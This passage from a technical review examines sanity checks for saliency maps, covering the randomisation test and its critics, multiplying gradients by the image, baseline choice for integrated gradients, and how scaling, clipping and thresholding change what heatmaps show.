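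After the exchange, the two groups still disagreed about magnitude. Both had stretched each map to a fixed range before displaying it. Sundararajan and Taly considered this a flaw, even in their own figures, because scaling destroys information that distinguishes the networks. As the weights become random, the score for the original label drops and the sum of the attributions falls towards zero. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that scaling can hide such properties, but argued that this would not affect how people perceive the pictures.

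The footnote is correct about maps that have already been scaled, since nobody can see a total that the scaling has removed. It is weaker as an argument that the loss doesn't matter, because people might well perceive the maps differently if they all used the same scale. How differently is hard to predict, because a sum near zero can come from faint attributions or from strong ones of opposite sign, and only the faint ones would make a dim picture. Neither group tested this on viewers.

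Sundararajan and Taly established that the numbers from integrated gradients are sensitive to the weights, at least on MNIST, and the signed correlations of Adebayo and colleagues extend this to photographs. Adebayo and colleagues also established that the pictures can keep so much of the image that a viewer could easily miss the change. This second finding rests on the researchers' own inspection and on similarity measures, which are only rough substitutes for human perception.

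### When the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the maps of a trained and a random network can match because of the images used. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a faithful map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A map of a random network will highlight it too if the network responds to whatever stands out from the background. Such a match is not evidence for or against the attribution method. The same may be true of many ImageNet photographs, which tend to show one centred object.

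They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what stands out. In one, every image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group of classes determined the label. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, both with the plain gradient and with Guided Backpropagation, whereas the maps of a random network covered both photographs. In another task, images contained a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape, and both methods highlighted the right object for each network.

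The evidence consists of example pictures without similarity scores. The pictures show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not how strongly it usually does. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle that a map should depend on the model, but doubt whether the test is much use for choosing between methods, since both methods pass once the task is suitable.

### Why noisy maps do well

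The test's result can also depend on the similarity measure. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the test on integrated gradients with and without the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. On Inception, SSIM was about half as high without the factor, which suggests that much of the visible structure comes from the factor. Rank correlation was close to zero for both versions once the last layer was randomised. In a network that classifies sentences, both versions changed clearly. A language model represents each word by many numbers, and the researchers summed the signed attributions for these numbers to get one value per word. They think the influence of the input largely cancelled in the sum, much as red and green cancel at pixel A in the four-pixel example.

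Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified a more basic problem, which is that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score. For a patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the product

$$\frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2\,c_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B},$$

where $m$ is the average value in the patch, $v$ the variance, $c_{AB}$ the covariance of the two maps and $k_1$, $k_2$ are constants. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of zero, which makes the second fraction small. Binder and colleagues prove that, if negative covariances are ruled out, zero covariance gives the lowest expected similarity. They prove the same kind of result for rank correlation and for a normalised squared difference.

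The gradients of deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise, so the plain gradient may have passed the test partly because its maps were already noisy. Conversely, SSIM can overstate similarity, because both fractions in its formula are close to 1 where both maps are flat and close to zero. A large background of this kind can raise SSIM in roughly the way that shared zeros raise rank correlation.

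### What survives in the lower layers

Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map must leave the lake dark before and after the upper layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues conclude that a faithful method's maps should stay somewhat similar under this kind of randomisation, and that a method can score better on the test only by being less faithful, for example by being noisier. Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve even more similarity. In ResNet-34, one such network, the class scores themselves stayed clearly correlated with the original scores after a single layer's weights were randomised.

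Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose a unit has two groups with the same number of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the chance that the weak group overtakes a positive contribution from the strong group under random weights is no more than $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan 10$, or about 3%. Random weights easily flip the sign of a contribution but seldom reverse such a large difference in size. This fits Binder and colleagues' view that the test is especially misleading for absolute values, which keep the size and discard the sign.

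Binder and colleagues undertook their study because two tests had contradicted each other. They took the 30 patches that each map ranked highest, replaced them one after another with blurred copies, and measured how far the classifier's output fell. On three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it had ranked below them in the randomisation test. They concede that blurring is imperfect too, because a partly blurred photograph is an unusual input. But a method that picks out patches the classifier needs can hardly be just an edge detector. They recommend using the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights have some effect, and not to rank the methods that pass.

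### Attempts to repair the test

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) proposed two modifications to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) gives the detailed results. The first, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, and randomises the network from the bottom up. The averaging made the plain gradient and SmoothGrad look much less sensitive to the weights but barely affected Guided Backpropagation, so noise had evidently inflated the apparent sensitivity of the gradient methods. Even so, the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise of the kind that averaging removes accounts for a small part of the gap.

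The second modification, Efficient MPRT, does without a similarity measure. It sorts the signed values of a map into bins, calculates the share $p_i$ in each bin, and takes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ as a measure of how complex the map is. With $e$ for the trained network's map and $\hat{e}$ for the map after every layer has become random, the score is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

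A higher score counts as better, on the assumption that a randomised network should produce a less orderly map than a trained one. Guided Backpropagation scored higher than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, again reversing the original ranking.

That reversal is less decisive than it sounds, because the entropy depends on how many pixels have each value and not on where those pixels are. If randomisation moved every highlight from the bird to the branch beneath it, the maps would highlight different objects but the score would be zero. Hedström and colleagues report that the new versions were generally more reliable than the original under small and large disturbances, though not always by a significant margin. All the attribution methods scored poorly, with small differences between them. They also all changed to some degree when the weights did, so even Guided Backpropagation meets the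 yes-or-no standard of Binder and colleagues.

### Use of the test since 2025

Researchers still use the test regularly, often with some of these reservations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by name and keeps the test as a complementary diagnostic. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations for classifiers of satellite and aerial images, uses the entropy version. The test still has no standard similarity measure. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists SSIM and correlation for heatmaps and allows any other suitable measure.

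*qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own explanation map, with no negative values. After all the weights were randomised, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, where 1 means that the two are proportional. But the rank correlation across image patches was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, compared with 0.10 expected by chance. This can happen when all the values are positive and of similar size. For example, the two-pixel maps (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) put the pixels in opposite order, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98. Values of similar size don't give signed maps a high cosine similarity unless their signs also agree. Taking absolute values before computing the cosine therefore creates the same problem.

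Even results from a familiar measure are open to more than one reading. *FedXCrop* (2026), which detects diseases in photographs of leaves, ran the cascading test on 40 images of apple leaves:

| Part of the network with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Classifier and last five feature blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
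| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The numbers are rank correlations with the trained network's map. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map regardless of what the classifier learned. The first two rows support this only weakly. Most of the network still has its trained weights at that stage, so a SmoothGrad map that depended on features learned in those layers would also stay similar. The last row is better evidence, and the two methods' correlations are much closer together there.

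In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), the correlation for a steering network's maps fell to 0.44 partway through the cascade, then rose to 0.56 once every layer was random. The study attributes the remaining correlation to the geometry of the input, which gradient-based explanations are known to retain. For a second driving network, the maps became almost constant and the rank correlation was undefined. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead gives constant maps a similarity of 0, which counts as an excellent score.

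A correlation of 0.56 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated networks would give on the same images. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making that comparison routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to emotion in a dead salmon that had been shown photographs of people. The proposal is to treat a randomised copy of the network as the null hypothesis, and to accept a finding only if it stands out from what the same method gives on the copy. Sundararajan and Taly made a similar comparison in 2018 when they calculated their floor of 0.424. Without that figure, a correlation of 0.4 on the non-black pixels would have looked like evidence that integrated gradients partly ignores the weights.

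## Multiplying the gradient by the image

The junco stayed visible in the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients after much of the network had been randomized. Both methods multiply by the photograph. Gradient times input does so directly, and integrated gradients does so through the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, which equals the image when the baseline is zero. Researchers disagree about whether multiplying by the image is part of the explanation or only makes the map sharper.

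### Why some methods include the factor

The best argument for multiplying the gradient by the image comes from linear models. In a linear model, the gradient for each input is its weight $w_i$, and the product $w_i x_i$ is that input's contribution to the score. An input with a value of zero therefore contributes nothing, however large its weight. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes inspecting these products as common practice.

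Integrated gradients gives the same result relative to a baseline. The derivative of a linear model is $w_i$ at every point on the line from the baseline to the image, so

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 w_i \, d\alpha = (x_i - x'_i)\,w_i.$$

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, gives half this amount because its integral mistakenly includes an extra factor of $\alpha$. As a result, the attributions would add up to only half the change in score. The error doesn't affect the paper's point that a linear model with random weights has a gradient of white noise, while its integrated-gradients map is a noisy copy of the image.

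For a deep network, the factor follows from the chain rule, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains. Moving along the line changes pixel value $i$ at the rate $(x_i - x'_i)$, so the score changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

Adding this up from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change in score, so completeness depends on the factor.

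Gradient times input has a weaker justification in deep networks. It treats the gradient at the photograph as constant all the way down to an all-zero image, which can be very inaccurate. For the fireboat photograph, the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog reports a predicted probability of 0.999961, but the products of gradient and image add up to only 0.000046. The sum is so small because the probability had levelled off long before the image reached full brightness.

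### The four pixels after multiplication

Adding the channels of the four-pixel example and then multiplying by the intensity gives these values:

| Pixel | Summed gradient | Intensity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | +9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0.5 | −6 |
| D | +1 | 1 | +1 |

Before the multiplication, B was the strongest positive pixel. It is black, so it vanishes, and D, with a summed gradient only a ninth as large, becomes the only positive pixel in the map. (A was already zero before the multiplication.)

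Whether this is a mistake depends on what the map is for. If the score is linear and you want to know how the image's score differs from a black image's, B contributed nothing. But if you want to know where brightening the image would raise the score most, the answer is B, and the multiplied map hides it.

### Edges from the photograph and objects that disappear

Smilkov and colleagues found that multiplication tends to make maps simpler and sharper, but they couldn't tell how much of the sharpness came from the photograph. A boundary between dark and light in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. For example, suppose the gradient is 2 everywhere around a boundary between dark grey, with an intensity of 0.1, and light grey, with an intensity of 0.9. The product is 0.2 on one side and 1.8 on the other. A viewer would see a crisp edge and probably assume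 the network had detected it, though the network is equally sensitive on both sides.

If a classifier recognises a black ball on a white background and black is 0, the multiplied map can never highlight the ball, however much the classifier relies on it. Integrated gradients likewise gives zero attribution to any pixel that equals the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the map leaves the black parts of the animal dark. It also describes a hypothetical medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a patient's blood sugar of zero would get zero attribution, although such a level would be fatal.

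Which objects disappear can depend on nothing more than how a programmer stores the image. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits with intensities from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every intensity, so that black was −1 and white was 0. The weights were the same, and a change to the constants in the first layer cancelled the shift:

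$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m, \qquad m = -1$$

The two networks therefore give identical predictions and gradients for every digit. Their gradient-times-input maps differ because, in the second network, the product is zero on the white strokes and can be large on the black background. Integrated gradients also differ between the networks when the baseline is zero, but not when the baseline is black in each encoding.

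Kindermans and colleagues also shifted the images by a checkered pattern instead of a constant, again without affecting the predictions. The checks then appeared in the integrated-gradients maps with either baseline. Anyone who knew about the shift could remove them by adding the same pattern to the baseline, because the two patterns would cancel in $(x_i - x'_i)$. The experiment is a good reason to check what a value of zero means in the images before multiplying the gradient by them.

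### How much of the map is the photograph

To see what the image contributes without any network, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied each ImageNet photograph by two random vectors and compared the two products on all their similarity measures. The photograph dominated the products, which stayed similar even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods that multiply the gradient by the image might mostly return the input when the gradients look noisy, as they often do. They also multiplied a photograph by the output of an edge detector, which involves no classifier, and the result looked strikingly like a saliency map.

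This experiment measures how much similarity the image alone can produce, not how much of a real map comes from the image, because a trained network's gradients aren't random numbers. Kokhlikyan and colleagues came closer to measuring the image's share of a real map with their randomisation test on Inception, in which leaving out the image factor roughly halved SSIM. They made ten random draws at each stage. From the third stage on, the maps without the factor looked random, while the maps with it still had the structure of the photograph. Their main results are for a single image, but averages over ten images showed a similar pattern. In a network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, the maps with the factor still followed the input, while the maps without the factor showed almost no trace of the input.

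They found no such difference for text. After they randomised BERT, the language model in their sentence experiment, the median cosine similarity to the original explanation was close to zero with or without the factor. One reason is the cancellation within each word's sum. Another is that the numbers representing a word have no strong pattern like the outline of a bird. The factor is therefore mainly a problem for images, where people recognise the shapes it brings in.

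*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes a modified version of gradient times input that can remove the leftover shapes and is much more sensitive to randomised weights. For a network trained on randomised MNIST data, the ordinary product still showed the digit 3, but the modified one didn't. Binder and colleagues' criticism of the randomisation test applies here too, since a map can lose the outline without becoming more faithful.

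Switching from gradient times input to a more sophisticated method may not avoid the problem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for smooth enough models, any method with completeness and two other commonly required properties equals gradient times input plus a remainder. It suggests that the tendency to act like an edge detector may carry over to all such methods. How much carries over depends on the remainder, which can make up nearly all of the total attribution. For the fireboat, the products of gradient and input add up to almost zero, whereas integrated gradients must add up to nearly the whole probability.

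### Explanation or cosmetic improvement

In an appendix to *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) make the most direct case against multiplying the gradient by the input. They class the multiplication as post-processing and argue that it "artificially enhances the visualization" and helps only with images. They also cite findings that the input can dominate the map and that a harmless shift of the data changes the result. They concede that the product is the true contribution in a linear model.

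Singla and colleagues also report many failures in existing methods once they removed the factor. This supports their suspicion that the photograph was making some maps look good. It is less convincing as a criticism of integrated gradients, because without the factor the attributions no longer add up to the change in score, and a failure of the altered method doesn't show that the original was wrong. Kokhlikyan and colleagues calculated infidelity, which measures how badly attributions predict changes in the output, for both versions. Their scores don't settle the matter either, because they used small random disturbances for the version without the factor and the entire difference from the baseline for the version with it.

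Defenders of the factor reply that contribution and sensitivity are different quantities. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* by training a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 model, a chaotic system of three known equations. They used the equations to calculate reference values for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, then compared these with the network's attributions at 500 points. Each method grouped with its own reference. Correlations between the plain gradient's group and the gradient-times-input group ranged from −0.08 to 0.02 for signed values but reached 0.35 for absolute values, so dropping the sign made different quantities look more alike.

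This is good evidence that multiplying by the image changes what the map measures, and that neither map is a distorted version of the other. Agreement between methods that share this factor is therefore weak support for either one. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), gradient times input and integrated gradients had correlations of at least 0.96, while the plain gradient had a correlation of −0.35 with integrated gradients in one configuration. The study treats the agreement as consistency between related methods, not as proof that the explanations are right.

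Multiplying the gradient by the image therefore makes sense when a map is meant to show contributions relative to a stated baseline, but not when readers will take it as a picture of what the network is sensitive to. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at maps both with and without the multiplication, which at least lets readers see how much of the structure comes from the photograph.

### Attributions as a window over the photograph

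Multiplication by the photograph can also happen at the display stage. The code in the blog post on integrated gradients adds up the absolute attributions of the three channels at each pixel, then multiplies the photograph by the result, so pixels with small attributions become dim. The picture is easy to read and looks like the photograph with only some parts lit. Its texture and fine edges come from the photograph, even when the attributions are plain gradients.

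With integrated gradients and a black baseline, this display multiplies by the image twice. If $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient at a grey pixel of intensity $x$, the attribution is $x\bar{g}$ and the displayed brightness is proportional to

$$|x\,\bar{g}| \cdot x = x^2\,|\bar{g}|.$$

Two pixels with the same average gradient and intensities of 1 and 0.2 have attributions in the ratio 5 to 1, but their brightnesses in the window are in the ratio 25 to 1. A black object gets no attribution with a black baseline. A white baseline would give it a large attribution, but the window would still show it as black. In the four-pixel example with a black baseline and a linear score, the window would give A a value of 16, C 3, D 1 and B 0. A is now by far the brightest because the window adds absolute values.

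### What a different baseline does to the picture

If the score in the four-pixel example is linear, integrated gradients gives these attributions for different baselines:

| Baseline | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 0 | −6 | +1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0 | −4.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| White (1) | 0 | −9 | +6 | 0 |
| Farthest possible value | 0 | −9 | −6 or +6 | +1 |

Each of the first three rows correctly accounts for the change in score from its own baseline (−5, −4 and −3), but the pictures would have little in common. B is invisible with the black baseline and the strongest pixel with the white one, and C changes sign.

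The last row uses a baseline that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* considers as a fix for vanishing colours. It replaces each value with whichever end of the range is farther away, so no pixel can equal its baseline. But this baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph, which makes it a poor stand-in for missing information. For a pixel exactly in the middle of the range, such as C, the sign of the attribution depends on an arbitrary choice between black and white.

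A blurred copy of the photograph is a more intuitive baseline for missing detail. However, blurring hardly changes the inside of a smooth object, so $(x_i - x'_i)$ is close to zero there and the map is biased towards edges and fine texture. A baseline of random noise avoids this bias but leaves specks wherever the noise happens to match the photograph. Averaging the maps from many random baselines removes the specks, but in a linear model the average equals the map from the average baseline. For noise spread evenly between black and white, that baseline is mid-grey, so mid-grey pixels would still vanish from the map.

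The choice of baseline also affects numerical tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with one network. The score, DiffID, is higher if the prediction rises quickly when the top-ranked pixels are restored to the image and falls quickly when they are removed. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score, from 0.156 with zero to 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. In the same comparison, the paper's new method, which replaces the straight line with a path from coarse to fine structure, stayed between 0.314 and 0.345.

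Another disadvantage of a black baseline is that the images between it and the original may be unlike anything in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that training does not constrain the gradients there. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) applies both objections to medical images, where disease may be a subtle change in normal tissue. With an unsuitable baseline, the difference between the scan and the baseline can vanish in the diseased area, where it should be largest, and the map then suppresses that area. The paper proposes using a counterfactual baseline instead, a realistic version of the same scan without the signs of the disease.

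*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the search for a neutral baseline. The original proposal for integrated gradients called for an image with a score near zero and no signal of its own, but a black image doesn't meet the first condition for models that output the positions of objects. The paper argues that any image can be the baseline, depending on what the user wants to compare, because attributions only explain a difference. This is mathematically sound and consistent with the four-pixel table. It also means that readers can't fully interpret a heatmap without knowing its baseline, since a dark patch may be irrelevant to the model or may just have the baseline's colour.

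## Scaling, clipping and thresholding the values

A patch of a heatmap can also be dark because its attribution, though not zero, is small compared with the largest one in the map. Most screens divide brightness into 256 levels, from 0 for black to 255 for full brightness. Once each pixel has a single non-negative value $a_i$, the simplest way to fit the values into that range is to scale them in proportion:

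$$v_i = 255 \cdot \frac{a_i}{\max_j a_j}$$

In the four-pixel example, the summed gradients have sizes of 0, 9, 12 and 1, which become brightnesses of 0, 191, 255 and 21. Adding a fifth pixel with a value of 300 lowers the brightness of pixel C from 255 to 10, B from 191 to 8 and D from 21 to 1. A viewer would see one bright speck on black, although the gradients of the first four pixels have not changed.

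### How unevenly attributions are spread

Real maps usually resemble the version with five pixels. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels have much higher gradients than average, and that a map may be almost entirely black if these values are not capped.

Sundararajan and colleagues measured how unevenly attribution is spread across pixels. In their fireboat photograph, the 500 pixels with the largest attributions hold 7.7% of the total. These are roughly all that a proportionally scaled display shows, so it hides over nine-tenths of the attribution. In an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, their average attribution is about 160 times the average for the whole image, which is why everything else looks dark when the display is scaled to them. Across 63 images, it took around 150,000 of the million or so pixels to cover 80% of the attribution. The figure was similar for integrated gradients,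 gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation, so the problem isn't limited to one method.

*Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) found the same pattern in maps of diseased leaves. After scaling, most values for the plain gradient and Grad-CAM were close to zero, with fewer and fewer pixels at higher values. The paper's own method instead gave 72% of pixels a value of exactly zero, 15% a value between 0.2 and 0.3, and 13% a value above 0.9. A map like that is readable without capping, so the amount of correction a display needs also depends on the attribution method.

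### What clipping reveals and hides

To estimate how much a viewer misses, Sundararajan and colleagues ranked the fireboat's positive pixels from strongest to weakest and found the one at which the running total reaches 75% of the sum. A display with good coverage should make this pixel visible. The largest attribution in the map is about 25 times as large as this pixel's, so proportional scaling gives the pixel a brightness of 255/25, or about 10, which people can't distinguish from black.

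Clipping replaces every value above a cap $u$ with $u$ itself before scaling:

$$v_i = 255 \cdot \frac{\min(a_i, u)}{u}$$

Capping the values at the 99th percentile reduces the ratio from 25 to 5. The same pixel now has a brightness of 255/5, or 51, and is visible.

Clipping makes far more of the attribution visible, but it hides differences among the top 1% of values. Since the ratio fell by a factor of five, the cap must be about a fifth of the old maximum, so a pixel at the cap now looks the same as one with five times its attribution. If the percentile counts every pixel of a million-pixel image, about 10,000 pixels share full brightness, including the 500 that made up the plain display, and the viewer can't tell which of them have the strongest attribution.

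Taking the square root of the scaled values instead of clipping them would also reduce a ratio of 25 to 5, without creating ties at the top. But it would distort proportions across the whole map. For example, a pixel with a quarter of the maximum attribution would appear half as bright as the maximum. Clipping keeps the proportions correct for the 99% of pixels below the cap, which is a good reason to prefer it if graphical integrity matters more than the order of the strongest pixels.

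A percentile also depends on which pixels count towards it. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, nearly 80% of the values for a typical MNIST image are zero, so the top 1% of all pixels is about the top 5% of the nonzero ones. Clipping at the 99th percentile therefore affects a much larger share of the nonzero values in a handwritten digit than in a photograph with few black pixels.

Some papers clip the bottom of the range as well. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) raises everything below the 80th percentile to a lower bound $q$, caps everything above the 99th percentile at $u$, and stretches what remains:

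$$v_i = 255 \cdot \frac{\min(\max(a_i, q),\, u) - q}{u - q}$$

This leaves four-fifths of the pixels black. If the attributions are as uneven as those that Sundararajan and colleagues measured, where about 14% of the pixels held 80% of the total, the display loses only a modest share of the total attribution. Less obviously, subtracting $q$ exaggerates the contrast between the remaining pixels, which is partly why the picture looks cleaner. With $q = 1$ and $u = 5$, attributions of 2 and 4 are shown at 25% and 75% of full brightness, so one pixel looks three times as bright as another when its attribution is only twice as large.

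### The lesions missing from a retinal map

The most practical example of poor coverage comes from a photograph of the back of an eye. A panel of retina specialists had diagnosed a severe form of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They based this on tiny bulges in the blood vessels (microaneurysms) and bleeding throughout the image, and on possible abnormal vessels of a kind found in more severe cases. A network made the same diagnosis, and Sundararajan and colleagues computed its integrated gradients.

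The plain display highlighted some of these signs but left out many of the microaneurysms and haemorrhages, especially in the lower right of the image. The abnormal vessels were faint enough for a clinician to overlook. Clipping the same attributions at the 30th and 95th percentiles highlighted them.

A map that marks the right lesions is plausible but not necessarily faithful. Both pictures came from the same numbers, though, so the lesions were missing because of the plain display, not because of the network or the attribution method. The clipped picture also highlighted the irrelevant notch that suggested a possible fault in the training data, so better coverage can reveal a model's mistakes as well as confirm that it relies on relevant features. This is one image chosen as an illustration, and doctors more often preferred the plain maps across a larger set.

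### When every map reaches full brightness

Dividing each map by its own maximum also hides differences in magnitude between maps, and clipping at a percentile of the same map doesn't prevent this. Suppose three regions of one image have attributions of 10, 2 and 0.5, and three regions of another have 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005. The values in the first map are a hundred times larger, but both maps have brightnesses of 255, 51 and 13. A viewer would think that the network responded equally strongly to both images.

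Many programs use min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value before dividing by the range. This can make tiny differences look large. Attributions of 9.90, 9.95 and 10.00 become black, mid-grey and white, whereas division by the maximum would leave all three close to white. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss both kinds of scaling for class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. They argue that comparing maps across images requires a fixed range, but that the scaled values are very hard to explain to people outside the field. Per-image scaling gives all maps the same range, but comparing them also requires a common unit, which it doesn't provide.

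In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) studied a network for detecting defects in barley grains. When maps were scaled separately, their pixels seemed equally important even where the magnitudes differed drastically. The researchers drew one map of one grain four times, dividing it by its own maximum, the maximum over a set of maps, its own 99th percentile, and the 99th percentile over the set. They recommend the 99th percentile over the set, which makes brightness comparable between grains and stops a single extreme pixel from darkening all the maps.

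A weak response can therefore look like a strong one. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) gives the example of two photographs and a network unit that responds to bananas. If bananas fill the first photograph, scaling the map by its own values makes them less prominent, because they are everywhere. If the second contains no bananas, scaling amplifies any slight response, so the two maps can look alike. The paper instead scales each map using attributions from a large set of natural images, so that a map can be bright all over or dark all over.

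Scaling each map separately also hides differences in gradient size between classes. Smilkov and colleagues tested whether a method could tell two objects in a photograph apart by scaling the map for each class to run from 0 to 1 and subtracting one from the other. A pixel with the largest gradient in both maps then gets a difference of zero, even if its gradient for "cat" is a hundred times its gradient for "dog".

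Leaving out the scaling causes a different problem, which Mucsányi and colleagues point out for CALM, a method whose map for each class sums to that class's predicted probability. If the network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, a pixel that accounts for a tenth of each map has values of 0.09 and 0.005, which don't cancel when one map is subtracted from the other. Scaled maps compare where each class gets its support, while unscaled maps compare how much support it gets. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the finished picture looks much the same either way.

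A common scale can also be misleading when comparing maps from different models. Doubling all of a network's class scores doubles their gradients without changing any predicted label, so a brighter map doesn't necessarily mean that a network depends more on the image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares attribution methods on different kinds of network, takes absolute values and applies min-max scaling to every map before scoring it. Its stated aim is to measure where the relevance lies rather than arbitrary differences of scale, which makes sense when comparing methods with different units. Min-max scaling preserves the order of the pixels, so it can't affect tests that use only their rank, although taking absolute values can.

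### Brightness that depends on the response

On a shared scale, a map whose values are a hundred times smaller than another's will have no pixel brighter than 3 out of 255. The viewer can tell that the response was weak but not where it was. Several researchers have looked for a scale that dims weak maps and still works for a single image.

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) draws maps of where a network recognises a concept such as "striped", and sets their scale from example images. The user supplies pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't. For each picture, the program calculates the contraharmonic mean of the map (the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values), which lies closer to the high values than an ordinary average. The median over the pictures with the concept becomes the upper bound, and the median over the others becomes the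 lower bound. The program clips every new map to those fixed bounds, so an image in which the network finds no stripes can stay dark.

*CHiQPM* keeps per-image scaling but multiplies the result by a measure of how active the feature is. Its classifier represents each class by a handful of learned features, such as one that responds to a bird's red eye, and each feature has its own map $M^d$ and a single activation $f_d$ for the whole image. With $\mu_d$ for the average activation on training images in which the feature is clearly present, the values to be coloured are

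$$\frac{M^d}{\max M^d} \cdot \min\left(\frac{f_d}{\mu_d},\, 1\right)$$

If the red-eye feature reaches only a tenth of its usual activation, the strongest point of its map gets a tenth of the colour range instead of all of it. In one of the paper's examples, a bronzed cowbird's eye is pale and hard to see, and the feature is barely active. Because $\mu_d$ comes from the training data, the user doesn't need a second image for comparison.

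The formula works well in this model because training produces features that are either clearly on or clearly off, so the average of the "on" group is a natural reference. An ordinary class score has no such gap between on and off, so anyone applying the idea to a gradient map would have to choose a reference value, and that choice would affect the brightness of every picture. The formula also clips whole maps, since all activations above $\mu_d$ look equally strong.

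### How a cutoff draws a region

Thresholding reduces a map to two values, with everything above a cutoff in the marked region and everything else outside it. It makes a map easy to compare with an outline drawn by a doctor, but the size of the region depends heavily on the cutoff, and researchers use very different ones:

- *A fraction of the maximum.* The evaluation of class activation mapping that Mucsányi and colleagues describe used 20%. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), which locates targets in radar images, uses 45%.
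- *A fixed grey level.* According to *CLARiTy* (2025), a paper on locating disease in chest X-rays, the ChestX-ray14 benchmark cuts maps at levels of 60 and 180 out of 255.
- *A percentile.* *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) marks everything above the median.

Take an invented map of ten pixels with attributions of 100, 60, 40, 25, 15, 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1. These rules give it regions of very different sizes:

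| Cutoff | Pixels in the region |
|---|---|
| Grey level 180 (71% of the maximum) | 1 |
| 45% of the maximum | 2 |
| Grey level 60 (24% of the maximum) | 4 |
| 20% of the maximum | 4 |
| Median | 5 |

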